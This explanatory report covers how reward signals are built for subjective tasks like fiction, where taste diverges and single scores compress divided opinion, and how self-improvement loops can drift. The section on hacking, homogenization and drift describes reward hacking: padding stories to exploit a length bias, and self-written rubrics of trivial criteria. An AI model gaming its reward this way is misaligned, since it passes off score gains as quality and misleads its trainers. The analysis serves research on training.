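# Reward signals for subjective quality and the drift of self-improvement loops

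## How a judgement of quality becomes a reward

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer requests in a way people like. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, some procedure gives each output a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. Image generators can be trained the same way. The model in training is usually called the policy. It is a probability distribution that gives every possible output some chance of appearing in response to a given request.

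Rewards are easy to obtain for mathematics and programming problems whose answers can be checked automatically. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two such checks. The model puts its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box so that a rule can compare it with the known solution, and a compiler runs the model's programs against predefined test cases. The developers used no learned reward for these tasks.

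A request for a good short story has no such answer key. Two writers can respond to the same prompt with very different stories and both succeed, and no test case can determine which story is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field for statisticians, explains that the statistical problem is different too. A checker gives a nearly noiseless reward, and the hard part is finding successes, which may be rare. With stories, the hard part is inferring what people value from their noisy choices.

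*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested whether training on mathematics also improves writing. It used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline, with a correction for length. Training against a correctness checker gave scores of 29.9 with mathematics prompts and 35.1 with varied web questions, and a model trained on 46 times as many web questions did no better. Training against a reward model, which learns from human choices to score outputs by how much people would prefer them, gave 34.3 with mathematics prompts and 61.2 with chat prompts. The benchmark also measures preference, so it probably favours the preference-trained models somewhat, but the gap is large. It matters for much of what people do with these systems. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of language-model use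 is open-ended, such as creative writing, advice and explanation.

### From a choice to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model that can already follow instructions writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. These choices are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts.

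The stories can also come from people. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took 43,827 training pairs from a Reddit forum where users write stories to a shared prompt, and counted the story with more upvotes as the winner. In one winner it describes, a tyrant queen overcomes her opponents by absurd politeness. Call it story A. Suppose story B, written to the same prompt, has the queen win an ordinary battle, and a rater who reads both picks A.

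To turn many such choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each story has a hidden score r, and that

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If stories A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is one half. If A's score is one point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training penalty for each pair is −log P(the chosen story wins). A reward model that scores A one point higher receives a penalty of 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training on thousands of pairs adjusts the scores to predict the raters' choices as well as possible.

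Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding a hundred to every score therefore changes nothing, and a score of 9 does not mean "good" in any absolute sense. Since raters only compared answers to the same prompt, the data also give no basis for ranking a story against a recipe. When A wins 73% of the time, the formula does not distinguish between every rater wavering and 73% of raters firmly preferring A while the rest disagree.

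Fein and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model predicted the human choice in 78% of 2,480 pairs kept out of training, where guessing gives 50%. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the same type of model reached only 54.1% on 500 pairs judged by professional screenwriters. Among other differences between the two tests, Fein and colleagues threw out pairs with nearly equal upvotes, which removed many of the hard cases, and had far more human choices to train on.

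General-purpose reward models can be poor judges of fiction. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, tested eight of them on picking the preferred story from four, and half scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories reached 75.0%. Four language models did much of the original ranking in that test, and people checked the result, so the 75.0% measures agreement with rankings that partly reflect the language models' preferences.

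### From a score to a changed model

The score is only trustworthy for text that resembles what the raters saw. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason to keep the policy close to where it started; the other is that an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Training therefore maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference model is the earlier version of the policy, kept fixed. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. For each output the policy now produces, we take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, and the divergence is the average of these values. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the policy often produces outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly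 this divergence is penalised.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the request and y is a possible output. π(y | x) is the probability that the ideally trained policy gives to y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gave it. The reward of y is r(x, y). Each additional β points of reward multiply an output's odds by e, about 2.7. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, and it cancels when we compare two outputs for the same request.

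In the queen example, suppose the reference model writes story A 20% of the time and story B 80%, and A's score is one point higher. The trained policy then writes A about 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and 99.98% with β = 0.1. The raters' preference for A is a fairly mild 73% in all three cases. As β approaches zero, the policy produces only the highest-scoring of the outputs that the reference model could have produced, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The restriction to what the reference model could have produced is weaker than it sounds, because a language model gives nearly any text some tiny probability, and a small β can make very unlikely text much more likely.

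*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) stresses that the same solution holds whether the reward comes from human preference or from a correctness check, and that practical algorithms only approximate it. GRPO, a common one, samples a group of outputs for one request and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which inverts the formula. It calculates the reward from how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and so fits the policy to the raters' choices without a separate reward model. According to Lambert, the KL penalty remains the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026, but the training objective that Motwani and colleagues give omits it.

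### Other sources of the reward

In the formula, r doesn't have to come from people. A developer can prompt a language model to judge which of two stories is better. Fein and colleagues found that the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes 73% of the time. Their trained reward models did better, though much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developer must then convert the verdicts on pairs into a reward for each story. Li and colleagues pick one story in each group at random, then give every other story +1 if it beats that one and −1 if it loses.

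A judge can also work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual calculation, which adds the absolute weights of the desired properties the judge finds and the faults it does not find, then divides by the total absolute weight. Suppose the rubric for the queen's story gives 3 for a surprising but prepared ending, 2 for characters who speak distinctly, and −1 for spelling out the moral. A story that has such an ending, lacks distinct dialogue and leaves the moral unstated earns (3 + 1) / 6, or 0.67.

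Rubrics mostly shift judgements of taste elsewhere instead of removing them. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. One item requires exactly five artefacts, which anyone can count. Another requires engaging language that stimulates curiosity, so the judge has to rely on its own sense of what is engaging. *Writer-R1* (2026), a system for open-ended writing, prompts its judge to act as a rigorous academic reviewer, which favours a particular taste.

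For images, an aesthetic predictor serves as the reward model. This network learns from people's ratings to estimate how attractive they would find an image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same preference formula and KL penalty to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

Finally, the reward can be the model's own verdict. Motwani and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, and a story's reward under each criterion is the share of rival stories it beats. They assume that recognizing a good story is easier than writing one. To test this, they had small Qwen models choose the best of several of their own stories, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time. But a model that writes its own rubric could fill it with trivial criteria that any answer meets, a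 risk that *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) acknowledges in its own design. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that with an AI judge, the target becomes a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, rather than of human values themselves.

### Hacking, homogenization and drift

A higher score may mean better stories, but it may also come with unwanted changes. It helps to assess the two separately because they require different evidence.

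Reward hacking is a rise in the training score without a matching rise in the quality the score was meant to measure. When Fein and colleagues left out the step that balances story lengths, their reward model strongly favoured the longer story in most pairs. A policy trained on this score might learn to add three paragraphs of scenery to every story, which would raise its scores without making readers any happier. The stories might still differ from one another as much as before, since each would get its own scenery. All of this would happen in one training run against one fixed score.

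Homogenization is a fall in the variety of outputs, within one model or across several. The queen example with β = 0.1 is a case of this. If readers really do prefer story A, the score is accurate and anyone who asks for one story is better served, but if a thousand people ask, nearly all of them will get the same story.

Drift is a change in style or standards that builds up over rounds of a loop, without anyone choosing it or any outside check correcting it. Suppose a model marks its own stories, trains on the ones it marks highest, and repeats the process, and that its marks slightly favour short sentences. After twenty rounds, the average sentence has shrunk from eighteen words to eleven. Sentence lengths vary as much around the average as they did at the start, and readers like the stories about as much. This isn't reward hacking either, because the standard has moved along with the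 stories and the marks have not risen.

Real cases are seldom this clear-cut. When Motwani and colleagues trained with a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model showed no consistent gain and the outputs became less varied. When words for creatures spread through the prose of OpenAI's models, the open questions were whether a score had rewarded those words, whether other wording had disappeared, and whether their use was growing with each round of training.

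The label can also depend on what the score was meant to measure. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, give the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and run to at most 15 words. A reward model for writing quality gives 8.9 to a slogan that follows these instructions and 9.0 to one that does not. When they trained a model on writing quality alone, its writing results improved, but its accuracy on a test of following instructions fell from 83.36% to 80.41%. If the score was meant to measure only style, this drop is a side effect that the developers left out of the reward, but if it was meant to measure good answers, the drop looks much more like hacking.

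### Revising and retraining

Developers can use a model's judgement of its own work in two different ways, which *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists separately in its survey of earlier work. In self-critique, the model writes a draft, criticizes it and revises it. The draft and the criticism become part of the next request, so x changes in the formula but the policy doesn't. A story may get worse over ten revisions, but the next user still starts with the same model.

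In self-rewarding training, the judge's verdicts become the reward used to update the model's weights. In a simpler variant, the model selects some of its own outputs and is trained to imitate them. Either way, the change persists and the next round builds on it. A frozen judge cannot drift, although a policy can learn to exploit it. If the judge is updated along with the policy, its standards can move. To notice this, someone has to compare them with an external anchor, which is a judgement from a person or model outside the loop.

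The reference model matters just as much. Lambert notes that developers sometimes use a previous checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference. If they replace it after every round with the policy they have just trained, and keep the same reward, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds, the original model's probabilities have been multiplied by exp(k × r/β), as if β had been k times smaller from the start. In the example of the queen, ten rounds at β = 1 take story A from 20% to 99.98%, even though the KL penalty would look modest in most of them.

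## How far people agree about quality, and what expertise changes

A reward model gives each story one score, although the people whose choices it learns from may disagree about the story. The less they agree, the less the score can represent their judgements. Psychologists who study beauty have measured such agreement for decades, mostly with pictures, and their methods work for any kind of rating.

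### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Suppose a hundred people rate a hundred paintings from 1 to 7. Some paintings get higher ratings from nearly everyone, and this common part of the ratings is shared taste. Some people are generous and give high marks to everything. A person may also like a painting more than its general appeal and their own generosity would predict. If that liking lasts, it is private taste. The rest is noise, as when the same person gives the same painting a 5 one week and a 4 the next.

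One round of ratings can't separate private taste from noise, because an unusual mark might be either. Researchers therefore ask everyone to rate everything twice. An unusual preference that returns in the second session counts as private taste, and one that disappears counts as noise. A statistical model then divides the total variance of the ratings into components, one for each source. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used these components to define the beholder index:

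beholder index = private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

An index of 0 means that people's stable preferences are identical, and an index of 1 means that they have nothing in common. Hönekopp also proposed a second version, which counts differences in generosity as private taste, since a generous rater may really like everything more. The first version is the relevant one for a reward model trained on comparisons, because a generous rater thinks better of both stories, so generosity doesn't affect their choice.

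Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this method with 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna. Each rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Among the women told to follow their own taste, about a third of stable taste in faces was private (shared variance 1.179, private variance 0.677, index 0.36), compared with about three quarters for abstract paintings (shared variance 0.460, private variance 1.342, index 0.74).

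The other women had to rate the pictures as they thought people in general would. This lowered the index to 0.27 for faces, but only to 0.68 for paintings. The average ratings from the two groups of women correlated at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for paintings. People seem to know fairly well which faces others find attractive, but much less about which abstract paintings others like. If fiction is like painting in this way, asking raters to judge on behalf of a typical reader may not make them agree much more.

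Many older studies suggested far more agreement than this, partly because they used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable the average over all the raters is. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, point out that alpha rises as researchers add raters, even if the raters agree no better than before. In Leder and colleagues' data, alpha for the paintings was 0.92, although the ratings of any two women correlated at only about 0.2. Kramer and colleagues had ten students per trait rate 200 photographs of faces, and found that shared and private taste explained similar amounts of the variance in ratings of attractiveness, trustworthiness and dominance.

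The index also depends on the choice of material. If all the pictures have similar general appeal, the ratings have little shared variance and private taste looks more important. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose paintings and faces that ranged from disliked to well liked. Raters who compare two answers from the same model to the same prompt see a much narrower range, so private taste probably matters more there than a study of varied pictures suggests.

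### Faces, landscapes, artworks and voices

People agree much more about some kinds of material than others. In experiments described in *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018), people rated pictures of faces, landscapes, architecture and artworks, and in a separate task pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. On both measures, people agreed most about faces and next most about landscapes, and had little shared taste in architecture or art. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that people were about equally consistent with themselves in every domain, which suggests that the lower agreement about art isn't due to careless answers. Edward Vessel suggests that judgements of faces and landscapes affect everyday decisions, which leads different people to value similar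 features, and that nothing comparable makes tastes in buildings and paintings converge.

Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, tried to extend this idea to sound. They recorded 22 trained singers performing the same three melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias, and speaking the words to an adult and to an infant. Sixty-two listeners rated all 330 recordings twice. The researchers predicted the most agreement about lullabies, which they considered the most universal kind of singing, and the least about opera, but listeners agreed as much about opera as about lullabies, and less about pop. Half the listeners liked opera, and their familiarity with it may have given them common standards, though the sample was too small to establish this.

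The beholder index for the voices ranged from 0.59 for speech to infants to 0.75 for speech to adults. Agreement about speech to infants was relatively high mainly because several listeners found the baby talk annoying, so shared taste can consist of agreement about what is bad. The contrast between natural and cultural material holds for pictures but looks less certain as a general rule.

The largest of these studies to use photographs is Brielmann and Pelli's *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (2019). They asked 757 people to each rate the beauty of 225 of the 900 photographs in OASIS, a public collection of everyday pictures of people, animals, objects and scenes. Another 59 people rated 45 photographs twice. Brielmann and Pelli concluded from the two sets of ratings that shared taste accounted for 19% of the variance, private taste for 58% and noise for 23%.

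The 19% is probably too low. It is the average squared correlation between two people, which measures how well one person's ratings predict another's. Because both sets of ratings contain private taste and noise, this is a poor measure of what the two people share. In a variance-component model, the shared fraction is the correlation itself, which averaged 0.40. Brielmann and Pelli's own regression also supports a higher figure, since the average rating of a photograph explained 36% of the variance in individual ratings. With the same correction, the repeatable part of the ratings is about 0.88 and the beholder index is about 0.54, which puts everyday photographs between the Viennese faces and paintings. The true index may be slightly lower, because the 59 people gave both rounds of ratings in one sitting and may have remembered some of their ratings.

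### What an average can predict

The OASIS study contains an apparent paradox. Two people's ratings correlated at only 0.40, but when Brielmann and Pelli divided the raters at random into two halves, the average ratings from the halves correlated at 0.976. The Spearman–Brown formula relates the two figures. If r is the correlation between two individuals, the reliability R of an average over k people is

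R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.40 and k = 61, this is 24.4 / 25, or 0.976. The halves in the study actually contained 52 to 184 people, depending on the photographs, so the observed reliability is about what we should expect from modest agreement and a large group. Averaging the ratings of 61 people mostly cancels their private tastes and their noise, leaving an accurate measurement of the taste they share.

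An accurate average may still be a poor guide to any one person. To see how poor, suppose two people each choose the more beautiful of two photographs picked at random. For each person, take the rating of the first photograph minus the rating of the second. The sign of this difference determines the choice. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the two people's differences also correlate at r, and the probability that they have the same sign is

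P(same choice) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.40 this gives 63%. Two people who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time.

If we replace one of the people with a perfect predictor of average taste, the correlation rises to √0.40, or 0.63, because the shared part makes up 40% of the variance in an individual's ratings. The formula then gives 72%. As a rough check, average ratings in the regression explained 36% of all the variance, or about 42% of what remains after removing differences in generosity. The square root of 0.42 is 0.65, which also gives about 72%.

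A predictor with perfect knowledge of average taste would therefore contradict an individual in about 28% of pairs, and adding raters would not help, since the average is already almost exact. This ceiling of about 72% agreement is relevant when judging a reward model for stories that matches individual choices only seven or eight times in ten. Information about the particular person could help, since by the same formula someone who rates the photographs twice would make the same choice both times in about 84% of pairs.

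These percentages come from a model in which ratings are normally distributed, people choose whatever they would rate higher, there are no ties, and every pair of people agrees equally well. In the actual data, the scale had only seven steps, the average ratings were skewed, and the correlations between pairs of people varied widely, with some negative. The model also draws both photographs at random from the whole collection. The predictor would do better than 72% if a researcher kept only pairs with a large difference in average rating, and worse if the two photographs were nearly equal in general appeal.

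We can apply the formula to the other studies. Bruder and colleagues report how well each person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's. They give this correlation for the voices in their own study and for Vessel and colleagues' pictures, recalculated from the public data. The last column of the table treats that average as if it were a perfect measure of shared taste.

| Material | Correlation of one person with the average of the others | Predicted match with the person's choices |
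|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 82% |
| Landscapes | 0.60 | 70% |
| Speech to infants | 0.54 | 68% |
| Lullabies | 0.51 | 67% |
| Opera singing | 0.49 | 66% |
| Pop singing | 0.40 | 63% |
| Interior architecture | 0.40 | 63% |
| Exterior architecture | 0.38 | 62% |
| Speech to adults | 0.36 | 62% |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 60% |

Even the best possible single score for artworks could thus rank two out of five pairs differently from a given viewer. None of these studies used prose. Fiction is a cultural product like painting, which suggests that any single score for it would also often differ from individual readers' judgments, but a story can also have faults that nearly every reader notices, such as a plot that contradicts itself.

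### Whether experts agree more

If ordinary people disagree this much, a developer might prefer to ask experts. Experts might agree more with one another, be more consistent with themselves, or apply a standard the developer thinks is better. The evidence for each of these benefits is rather different.

Research on creativity has relied on expert agreement since the early 1980s, when the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the Consensual Assessment Technique. Several people who know a field independently rate a set of poems, stories or collages. They receive no criteria and compare the works with one another, not with an absolute ideal. If their ratings agree well enough, the researcher uses the average as a measure of creativity. Studies usually report this agreement as Cronbach's alpha, which tends to rise with the number of raters, so a high figure may partly reflect the size of the panel.

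In 2008 James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues tested whether novices could replace experts as judges of poetry. Ten experts and about a hundred students rated 205 short poems. The students agreed with one another less than the experts did, and the average ratings of the two groups correlated at only 0.22. A larger group of students would have given a more reliable average, but there is no reason to think it would have been closer to the experts' average. The researchers later found a much closer match for short stories, so the gap seems to depend on the form, perhaps because most people have read many more stories than poems.

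Expertise made little difference to agreement in *Warm, lively, rough?* (Specker, Forster and colleagues, 2020). Fifty art history students and fifty psychology students rated abstract works by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter, and separate lines and colours from these works, on 14 scales such as warm–cold. The art history students scored about three times as high on a test of art knowledge, but private taste dominated in both groups' judgements of whole artworks. For liking, the beholder index was 0.81 among art history students and 0.91 among psychology students; for interest, it was 0.95 and 0.98. The art history students agreed more about combinations of lines, but showed no consistent advantage on most of the other material.

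The study used only three artworks, chosen to be fairly similar, and the method gives no margin of error for the index. A second group of fifty lay people produced the same general pattern, though individual values shifted. The art history students also lacked the decades of practice that a critic or painter may have. The clearest result is that people can largely agree that a picture is warm and still disagree widely about whether they like it. For whole artworks, the index over both groups was 0.34 for warm–cold, 0.41 for happy–sad and 0.43 for heavy–light, compared with 0.86 for liking. Similarly, raters using a rubric for stories might agree that the dialogue is spare but not that the story is good.

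Experts may not be very consistent either. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor and winemaker, tested the judges at the California State Fair wine competition from 2005 to 2008. Each panel tasted 30 wines, including three unmarked samples from the same bottle. Only about a tenth of the judges scored all three samples within a single medal band, and another tenth sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. Tasting 30 wines in a row tires the palate, so experts may be more reliable in calmer conditions than these results suggest. Still, the results show that a professional's single verdict can contain a lot of noise, which only repeated blind tests would reveal.

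Among Bruder and colleagues' listeners, those with more musical training and engagement agreed more closely with the group's average. The correlation between musical sophistication and agreement was 0.40 for opera and lullabies and 0.33 for pop, but about zero for speech, so musical knowledge seems to help specifically with music. Most of the group were lay listeners, so the more musical ones were not applying a separate standard. They may have heard the same merits more clearly, or rated them with less noise.

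### Hume's judges and Bourdieu's classes

These findings bear on an old dispute about what expert taste is. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume accepted that people's feelings about art differ but denied that all judgements are equally good. He argued that some people are better judges because they have delicate perception, long practice, experience in comparing works, good sense and freedom from prejudice, and he took their joint verdict to be the true standard of taste. He illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

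The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a different account in *Distinction* (1979), which draws on surveys of French people in the 1960s and found that taste was closely related to education and social origin. People with little schooling tended to say that a sunset or a first communion would make a beautiful photograph, while the highly educated were more willing to accept cabbages or the bark of a tree. Bourdieu argued that families and schools teach people to like what their class likes, and that the educated then treat this training as a natural gift that sets them above others. On this account, experts agree because they were taught similar tastes, so their agreement is not evidence that they perceive something real.

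Specker and colleagues test a prediction drawn from Hume, that experts should agree more if artworks have true effects and experts perceive them more sensitively. Their results count mildly against it. But agreement among experts wouldn't favor Hume over Bourdieu, since both expect people who have studied the same art to agree. A better test would check whether experts can notice, blind, a feature that someone can then verify independently, like the key in the barrel. It would also compare experts from unrelated traditions, since common schooling could hardly explain agreement between them.

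Behavioural genetics offers some evidence for Bourdieu's side. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* finds that, for abstract images, differences in how typical people's tastes are appear to come entirely from their environment, including the environment that family members share. This is unusual for a trait in adults. It fits the idea that upbringing shapes how people respond to art, but it doesn't show whether upbringing taught them about social rank or about looking carefully.

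An experiment that the critic I. A. Richards published in 1929 supports both Hume's and Bourdieu's views. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the poets' names and asked for criticism. Many praised a bombastic piece by the popular poet Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received. Donne's reputation was then at its height, and George Orwell later remarked that most of these readers would no doubt have revered the poem had they seen his name. Bourdieu's followers can point out how much of the admiration for Donne depended on his name. Hume's followers can reply that these students were not yet good judges, and that removing names is how to remove prejudice.

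### Experts and ordinary readers on AI writing

Orwell's account of Richards appears in Davis (2024), *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, a reply to a widely reported study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024). They took poems by ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, imitate each poet. They used the first five poems it produced for each, without selecting the best. In one experiment, 1,634 people tried to tell the AI poems from the human ones and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In another, 696 people rated five AI poems and five human poems on 14 qualities. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and every AI poem scored higher than every human poem.

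Readers' beliefs about the author mattered nearly as much. Readers who thought an AI had written a poem rated it about 0.8 points lower than readers who thought a poet had written it, whatever its real origin. The 230 readers who were told nothing about authorship were more likely to attribute a poem to a human if they liked it, and Porter and Machery concluded that people mistook their own enjoyment for a sign of a human author. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), which reanalyses these readers' 2,300 judgements, argues more broadly that people who love AI-generated art tend to think a human made it. A developer who wants to know whether readers like the words themselves therefore has to hide the source.

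Porter and Machery attribute the preference to accessibility. The AI poems were simpler, and readers more often complained that the human poems made no sense. Few participants knew much about poetry, and in the first experiment nine in ten read it a few times a year or less. Davis accepts this explanation but thinks the AI poems are very poor. With one arguable exception, he finds no original thought, metaphor or phrase in them. He notes that the human poems were difficult and that more popular poets such as Longfellow or Kipling might have done better. He also found that a simple rule based on stanza and rhyme separates the AI poems from the human ones with about 88% accuracy, so anyone who knew what to look for could easily tell them apart.

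Davis's low opinion is that of one well-read critic, and the experiment had no expert group to compare with the ordinary readers. Participants who reported more experience with poetry were no better at identifying the AI poems, but this is weak evidence of which poems a practised reader would prefer. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes an earlier test that included only one expert. In that test, the verse generator Deepspeare did better than human poets on rhyme and metre but worse on emotion and readability.

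More educated readers have since failed to tell AI poems from human ones too. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 32 humanities students and 18 graduates each read three poems by established poets and three by a model that had gone through a poetry workshop. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's poems as human, a difference that chance easily explains. The researchers had picked 18 of the model's 30 poems to avoid near-duplicates, which may have made it look more inventive than it was. This study, too, tested recognition, so it doesn't show which poems the readers would have called better.

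Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared expert and ordinary readers directly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. These writers and three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, following identical instructions with sample excerpts. The MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

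The two groups disagreed about which passages were better written. MFA readers chose the AI passage in about 27% of pairs, and general readers chose it in about 57%. These percentages come from the reported odds ratios of 0.13 for MFA readers and 1.82 for general readers, where a value above 1 favours the AI. Each ratio divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins. Because one is the reciprocal of the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds that the AI passage wins. MFA readers also strongly preferred the human passages for faithfulness to the author's style, while general readers had no clear preference.

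The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. MFA readers now chose the AI passage as better written in 58% of pairs, and general readers in 70%. A leading AI detector had flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones. Before this training, MFA readers were less likely to choose passages that the detector scored as more AI-like, and the density of clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. General readers showed no such tendency. So experts and general readers seem to have disagreed originally in part because experts had learned to dislike a recognizable machine style that other readers didn't notice or didn't mind.

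Reading blind, the MFA writers preferred a machine's imitations to those of their colleagues, which is some evidence against the view that experts merely defend their own group. It doesn't refute Bourdieu, because the machine had learned from prize-winning authors of the kind that MFA programmes teach people to admire. The passages were also short, and the human competitors were imitating someone else's voice, so the result doesn't mean that readers would prefer an AI novel to one by the original author.

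Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a later blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. That is close to the 57% among general readers in their own study, although the quiz-takers were self-selected. The quiz did not retest the finding about MFA readers, which still rests on 28 people.

The experts also agreed with one another much more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, MFA readers scored 0.41 for writing quality in the first comparison and general readers scored 0.08. For two-way choices this measure behaves approximately like a correlation, so we can use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how reliable a group's verdict is. Three MFA readers judged each pair, which gives a reliability of about 0.68, and it would take about 24 general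 readers to match that. Some of the experts' agreement may come from a shared reaction to the machine style, but their agreement score rose to 0.67 after the extra training had removed most of that style.

Reliability and price alone can't tell a developer whether to hire a few experts or 24 ordinary readers, because the two panels would be reliable about different things. With the untrained models, adding MFA readers would make it more certain that that group prefers the human passages, while adding general readers would make it more certain that they prefer the AI passages. Collecting more ratings therefore doesn't settle which group the developer ought to ask.

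## What a reward model learns from divided opinion

Developers usually fit a single score to all readers' choices, even when the readers have different tastes. The score is a compromise between those tastes, and the fitting method determines which tastes it reflects least.

### Four poems and one score

Suppose three groups of readers, of equal size, compare four poems. The first group loves poem A, the second loves B and the third loves C. Everyone puts poem D second and chooses at random between the other two.

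When readers compare A with D, only the first group picks A, so D wins two thirds of the time. D does equally well against B and C, so it wins 67% of its comparisons overall. When readers compare A with B, the first group picks A, the second picks B and the third splits evenly. A therefore wins half its comparisons with B, half with C and a third with D, or 44% on average. B and C also average 44%.

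A Bradley–Terry model fits these choices by giving A, B and C a score of 0 and D a score of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). D comes first although it is nobody's favourite. The formula reproduces every win rate exactly. A single population that mildly preferred D and often wavered would produce the same data, so testing the model on more anonymous choices would never reveal the three groups. To find them, the developer would have to record who made each choice and notice that people who pick A over D also always pick A over B and C.

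Training then makes the compromise poem, D, more common. If the reference model writes each poem 25% of the time, the ideally trained policy writes D 40% of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.1 it writes D 99.7% of the time, so readers almost never get the poem they love.

### Why strong likes count for little

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the example reflects a general rule. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats another. The term comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

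A poem's Borda count is also its average percentile, meaning the share of all poems that a reader likes less, averaged over readers. Percentiles compress strong feelings. If a reader's liking for poems follows a normal distribution, a poem one standard deviation above that reader's average is at the 84th percentile, compared with the 50th for an average poem. Going from two standard deviations to three only moves a poem from the 98th percentile to the 99.9th, so whether a reader finds a poem very good or the favourite of a lifetime hardly affects its score.

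This is why a fitted score can differ from average liking. Suppose every reader values their favourite at 10 and the two poems they don't care about at 0. If D is worth 6 to everyone, it has the highest average, since each favourite averages 3.3. If D is worth 3, each favourite averages slightly more than D. But readers make the same choices in both cases, so the reward model learns the same scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, however many there are.

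They also proved that, under some mild conditions, the two orders agree if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every output. Raters' random errors may well be distributed this way, but tastes often aren't, because some works divide people more than others. For example, opinions of poem A run from 0 to 10, while everyone gives poem D the same value.

A simulation in the same paper shows how large the effect can be. It used options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number, but half the people valued an option above 0.8 at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The divisive options near 1 had the highest average value, but the learned scores followed the Borda count, which places those options far below the uncontroversial ones just under 0.8.

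### Paintings made from a poll

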